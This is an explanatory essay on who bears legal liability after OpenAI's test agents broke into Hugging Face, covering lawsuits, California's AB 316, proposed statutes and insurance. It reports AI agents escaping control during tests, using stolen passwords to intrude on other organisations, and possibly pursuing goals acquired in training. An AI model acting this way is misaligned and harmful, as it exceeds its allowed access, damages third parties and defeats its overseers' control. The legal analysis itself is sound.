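If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's servers to do well on a test the company had set, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, however carefully it had hired and supervised him. OpenAI admits that its agents broke in, but American law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who wants stricter liability for AI developers, explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* why this makes a claim against OpenAI much harder.

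### What a victim would have to prove

Vicarious liability doesn't help the victim, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong that its developer would be liable for.

Computer-crime law has a different gap, which concerns intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without authorisation. Robert Morris broke this law in 1988 because he meant his worm to get into other people's machines. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's machines. Law firms cited by The Indian Express say no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would happen and running the system anyway (The Straits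 Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

That leaves negligence, which requires the victim to prove what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing an advanced model, and then that the developer's failure to take that care caused the harm. Developers can't yet verify that a model will behave as intended, and they hold most of the evidence. In July 2026, Weil doubted that OpenAI had clearly been careless, because it had trained its models not to do such things and had tried to isolate them, and because testing them without their usual restraints had some value.

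The reports published in August made the case for negligence much stronger, because a jury could call the restart of the tests on 7 July careless without needing a theory of AI safety. But the public knows about the restart mainly because OpenAI disclosed it, and the victim of a more secretive company might never learn of a similar mistake.

Even a victim who can prove negligence may not recover all its losses. If the attack had shut Hugging Face down for a week, thousands of businesses that rely on it might have lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not sue for negligence to recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. Businesses that lost only income in a Hugging Face outage could face the same objection.

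A case may also have several defendants. After one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests, had accidentally given the model internet access. The hacked company could sue both Meta and Irregular, which could then sue each other over how much of the damages each should pay. The law already works this way when a shop sells a faulty product that a factory made.

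### Amazon and Perplexity

A federal appeals court ruled on 5 August 2026 in a case closely related to some of these questions. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser includes an agent that can shop for its users, alleging that the agent covertly entered private customer accounts. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

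The ruling is less relevant to the Hugging Face incident than it sounds. A shopper who asks Perplexity's agent to reorder coffee lets it use her own account, and the dispute is over whether her permission is sufficient authorisation when Amazon objects. OpenAI's agents had no such permission, since they used stolen passwords. The difficulty in their case is intent, because no user had asked them to enter Hugging Face and nobody at OpenAI had chosen it as a target. The ruling was also only a prediction about how Amazon's claim would end.

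Many future cases will probably fall between these two. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of printer paper, and it breaks into a wholesaler's database to compare prices. The agent is working for a human, as Perplexity's was, but the user didn't ask for a break-in and had no right to permit one.

### The excuse that California has barred

California had already ruled out one defence to claims like these. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The final vote in the Assembly was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

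The law keeps every other defence. A defendant can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault.

Suppose a small hotel uses an AI agent to manage its suppliers, and the agent breaks into a laundry company's computers. The laundry sues the hotel for negligence. The hotel can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the laundry's losses came from an unrelated computer fault, that no hotel would expect its purchasing software to hack anyone, or that the developer deserves most of the blame. If the court agrees that the hacking was unforeseeable, the laundry recovers nothing from the hotel.

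The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis written for legislators that May, made an almost pure version of the "just a tool" argument. It said that AI systems are not responsible actors but "tools used by human beings", and that the only question in a lawsuit is which humans should be held responsible. But it accepted that courts might struggle when a system does something its owner did not want and no design choice explains. It quoted another committee, which expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably.

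Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that California's AB 316 would keep out any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that defendants could present such evidence anyway, and the Senate later amended the bill to make this explicit. A company therefore may not argue that the AI did it, but may still argue that nobody could have known the AI would do it, which was already the greater obstacle for a victim who has to prove negligence.

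The law firm Baker Botts confirms that the Act does not create strict liability. The defence that the Act removed may never have worked. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, and the only attempt the committee cited was the Air Canada case, in which the airline barely made the argument. The Act's main use may be to stop lawyers from telling a jury that the machine was to blame. Blaming the machine is one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described.

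### A lawsuit without the victim

Hugging Face has not sued, though it seemed the obvious company to test these rules. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that he wanted a way to hold AI companies accountable but was not planning legal action. He asked OpenAI for $100 million and full records of what its models had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out that nothing obliged OpenAI to agree.

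On 29 September a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face was doing nothing.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. Its wording fits the case better than the federal Act's, because a company can cause a break-in without carrying it out. LASST still has to show knowledge, and it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding a fact they strongly suspected (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

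LASST's case depends largely on what they had to know. If they only had to know that agents were reaching outside computers without permission, the warnings of May and June support the case. If they had to know that the agents would enter Hugging Face, there is little public evidence that they did, since OpenAI seems to have learned of that attack only afterwards.

LASST also needed another law to sue under, because only the owner or lessee of a computer can claim under the computer-crime law. It chose California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge an unlawful business practice if they lost money or property because of it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, campaigners and the public.

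There is some precedent for this. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that it thought unlawful. But OpenAI could answer that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the attack didn't take staff away from anything else.

The same problem affects LASST's use of Assembly Bill 316. LASST argues that OpenAI can't blame the agents because it both developed and deployed them. But the Act concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. For the Act to apply, the court would have to treat the hours LASST spent as harm that the AI caused.

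LASST wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly enter other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. It does not ask for damages, which a private plaintiff can't win under the Unfair Competition Law. A judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying the order, but because the order includes the word "knowingly", it might not cover another escape that nobody at the company expected. LASST has also asked the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and that broader order would do more to change how OpenAI tests its models.

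OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called Hugging Face "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California is in a stronger position than LASST because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. On 16 November he filed a 31-page complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the same court. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

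The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made deceptive statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. Bonta said that the attack on Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure counts losses of control rather than confirmed attacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, although the state points to an agent that allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

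The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, something that unreasonably harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Governments have used this old doctrine against factories that polluted the air and, more recently, against makers of lead paint and opioids. It appeals to California because the state doesn't have to sue on behalf of one injured company. But the agents are known to have harmed only a few organisations so far, which weakens the claim. California therefore relies on potential harm, arguing that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

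A court that accepted this argument could order changes before a worse accident happened. It would then be doing part of an inspector's job, although American judges have little experience inspecting AI laboratories.

California is asking for such an order and for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it gained through unfair practices and give up any profits it made from them. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, based on a count of individual brochures and other communications.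 OpenAI's public promises could therefore cost it more than its agents' conduct. The profits are harder to estimate, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state.

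The first part of this answer may be true, but it is a weak defence. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges and cargo in a storm off the American east coast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. If OpenAI's rivals also contained their agents badly, that would not by itself excuse OpenAI, and the rivals could be sued as well.

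A lawsuit could also reveal more than METR's investigation, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, quoted in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, thinks the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". California could, for instance, ask who approved the restart on 7 July. The public may not hear the answer if the parties settle first, as AECL did with the families of the Therac-25's victims.

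By 17 November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance.

### Other states and other claims

Other officials are still gathering evidence. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, which its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state had already joined a coalition of states seeking answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, puts the coalition at 15 states. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry.

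In June Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The two Californian lawsuits over Hugging Face name no individual, although California has left room to add 100 defendants later. On 28 September Florida also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT has told its users, including dangerous medical advice and alleged encouragement of violence. Those cases concern conversations, not agents, but they may settle whether a chatbot is legally a product, which matters for agents too. In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, people harmed by an AI agent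 will find it harder to sue under the strict liability rules that apply to a defective power tool.

### Proposals to change who pays

Several legislators want to settle such questions by statute. Their proposals differ over who should pay and what the victim should have to prove.

Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make somebody liable whenever an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. A user who intended the harm or was careless would pay, and so would a company that had adapted the model carelessly. If neither was at fault, the developer would pay, however careful it had been.

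Under this principle, the laundry would have to show that the agent broke into its computers, which would be a wrong if a person did it. It would not have to find out how the developer trained the model. If the hotel had used the agent sensibly, the developer would have to pay. But a patient harmed by an AI system's mistaken diagnosis might recover nothing if a careful doctor could have made the same mistake. The rule therefore resembles an employer's liability for its employees, with the developer as the employer. It is milder than strict liability for every harm AI causes.

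In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law, much as the European directive does. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and could not use a contract to avoid that liability.

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use at work. A developer that published enough information about its system would be immune from many claims over those professionals' mistakes. California's SB 813 would have courts presume that a developer was not liable if an approved private body had certified its model. The bill was in a state Senate committee in June 2025.

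| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California negligence law, with Assembly Bill 316 | Any developer, deployer or user who was careless | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | A user or intermediary at fault; otherwise the developer | That a human would be liable for the same conduct |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer | A defect that caused the harm |
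| RISE Act | The professional, if the developer qualifies for immunity | That the professional was careless |
| SB 813 | A certified developer only if the victim overcomes the presumption | Enough evidence to rebut it, besides the usual claim |

The RISE Act makes some sense when a lawyer copies a chatbot's invented court case into a brief, because she could have checked it. It would make less sense if she used an agent that took a hundred steps she never saw. She would then risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

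The audits and waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November might prevent an accident, but they would not by themselves compensate anyone harmed by one.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Weil would go further than the Rhode Island and New York bills. He wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI like blasting with explosives, crop dusting or keeping a tiger. The law holds people strictly liable for these activities because they remain seriously dangerous even when everyone is careful. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows that AI development belongs on the list. OpenAI's precautions failed, although it had instructed and trained its models not to behave this way and had tried to isolate them.

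He also explains why treating AI agents as employees would not be enough. Employers aren't liable when employees go off to pursue their own purposes. By the same rule, a developer would be liable if an agent broke the law to complete its task, but probably not if the agent was pursuing a goal it had accidentally picked up in training. It would be perverse to excuse the developer in that case, because an AI system with its own goals is among the failures that safety researchers fear most.

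Lior's approach avoids this result, since she denies that AI agents have frolics. Like the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, she thinks existing law can adapt to AI. History partly supports this view, since judges applied negligence to railways and cars without a new theory of liability. The California Assembly's analysis of Assembly Bill 316 mentions an essay by Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that the internet didn't need its own body of law, just as general rules about sales, injuries and theft had been enough for horses.

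Negligence law also becomes stricter as people learn about a danger. Calo expects that OpenAI can point to the lack of precedent, but thinks later defendants will not have that excuse. He said that proving someone could have anticipated an escape "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

However, this works only for dangers that resemble earlier ones, so somebody has to suffer the first accident of each kind. It also does nothing for victims of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. How much that matters depends on how often careful developers will cause serious harm, which nobody knows. The attack on Hugging Face is a poor guide, because the August reports suggest that ordinary caution after the warnings might have prevented it. The attack is better evidence for Weil's complaint that fault is hard to prove than for his claim that the danger remained even though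 OpenAI had been careful.

American courts also usually don't apply strict liability to activities that most people do, which is why it covers blasting but not driving. Millions of people use AI, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a court could plausibly apply strict liability to developers and not to users.

Another objection is that strict liability could discourage the tests that reveal what a model can do. OpenAI lost control of its agents while trying to measure a dangerous ability, and a company that feared having to pay for such an accident might test less. But it would also have to pay for any harm the untested model did later, so it would still have a reason to test. It would also have more reason than now to spend money on containing models during tests.

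### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil accepts that even under strict liability, a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. He proposes requiring developers to carry insurance once they use a model internally, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving customers. For risks too large to insure, he wants courts to add punitive damages to smaller cases, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took.

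Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a break-in that costs $10 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, so $900 billion of the catastrophe would go unpaid. That averages $9 million per test over 100,000 tests. A court can't collect this money after the catastrophe, but it can collect it from the developer after break-ins, which happen on average once in every 100 tests. For each break-in, the developer would then pay $10 million in compensation and $900 million in punitive damages.

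The idea is ingenious because it makes a company pay for a danger while it still has the money. But the amount depends almost entirely on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10 million, the right figure is $9 million, not $900 million, and no court could tell which estimate was correct.

American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful developer would never owe them. A legislature could change that rule, but not the US Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. In 2003 the Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are 90 times as large. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case. Weil's award would be for endangering people whom the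 company had not injured. A legislature might get closer to his aim by charging developers a fee for dangerous tests, though it would have to make the same guess to set the amount.

### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance is useful only if insurers will sell it, and many have been moving to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that protect company directors and professionals. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said it had no plans to do so yet.

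A business that uses AI agents may therefore have less cover than it thinks. If the dental practice in the earlier example has cyber insurance, that policy might pay for losses from the leaked bill, because such policies usually cover disclosures of private data. If the same agent told a patient to take the wrong dose of a painkiller, the practice would need its general or professional policy, and the new clauses might exclude the claim. Older policies often don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the customer to argue after the accident about whether it is covered.

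Some insurers now cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began working through a company called Armilla to cover losses from AI tools that perform worse than promised. The same year, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering up to $50 million of cover to businesses whose AI agents pass its tests.

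These sums would easily have covered the claim over Air Canada's chatbot, but not a large attack by hundreds of agents. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than private insurers cover at a single American nuclear site, and AI developers have no pool like the one reactor owners pay into.

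Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about one large loss. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single failure that hit thousands of customers at once. If 10,000 businesses run agents on the same model and one flaw costs each of them $1 million, the insurers owe $10 billion together. Insurers can protect themselves by limiting how many customers they cover for each model, but that also reduces how much insurance is available.

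Selling insurance together with safety tests has a precedent in the age of steam. In 1866, a year after the *Sultana* exploded, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sent engineers to examine each boiler and refused to insure the bad ones, which gave owners a reason to repair them. This worked partly because inspectors could recognize a sound boiler and because one boiler's explosion did not make the others explode, advantages that insurers of AI agents do not yet have.
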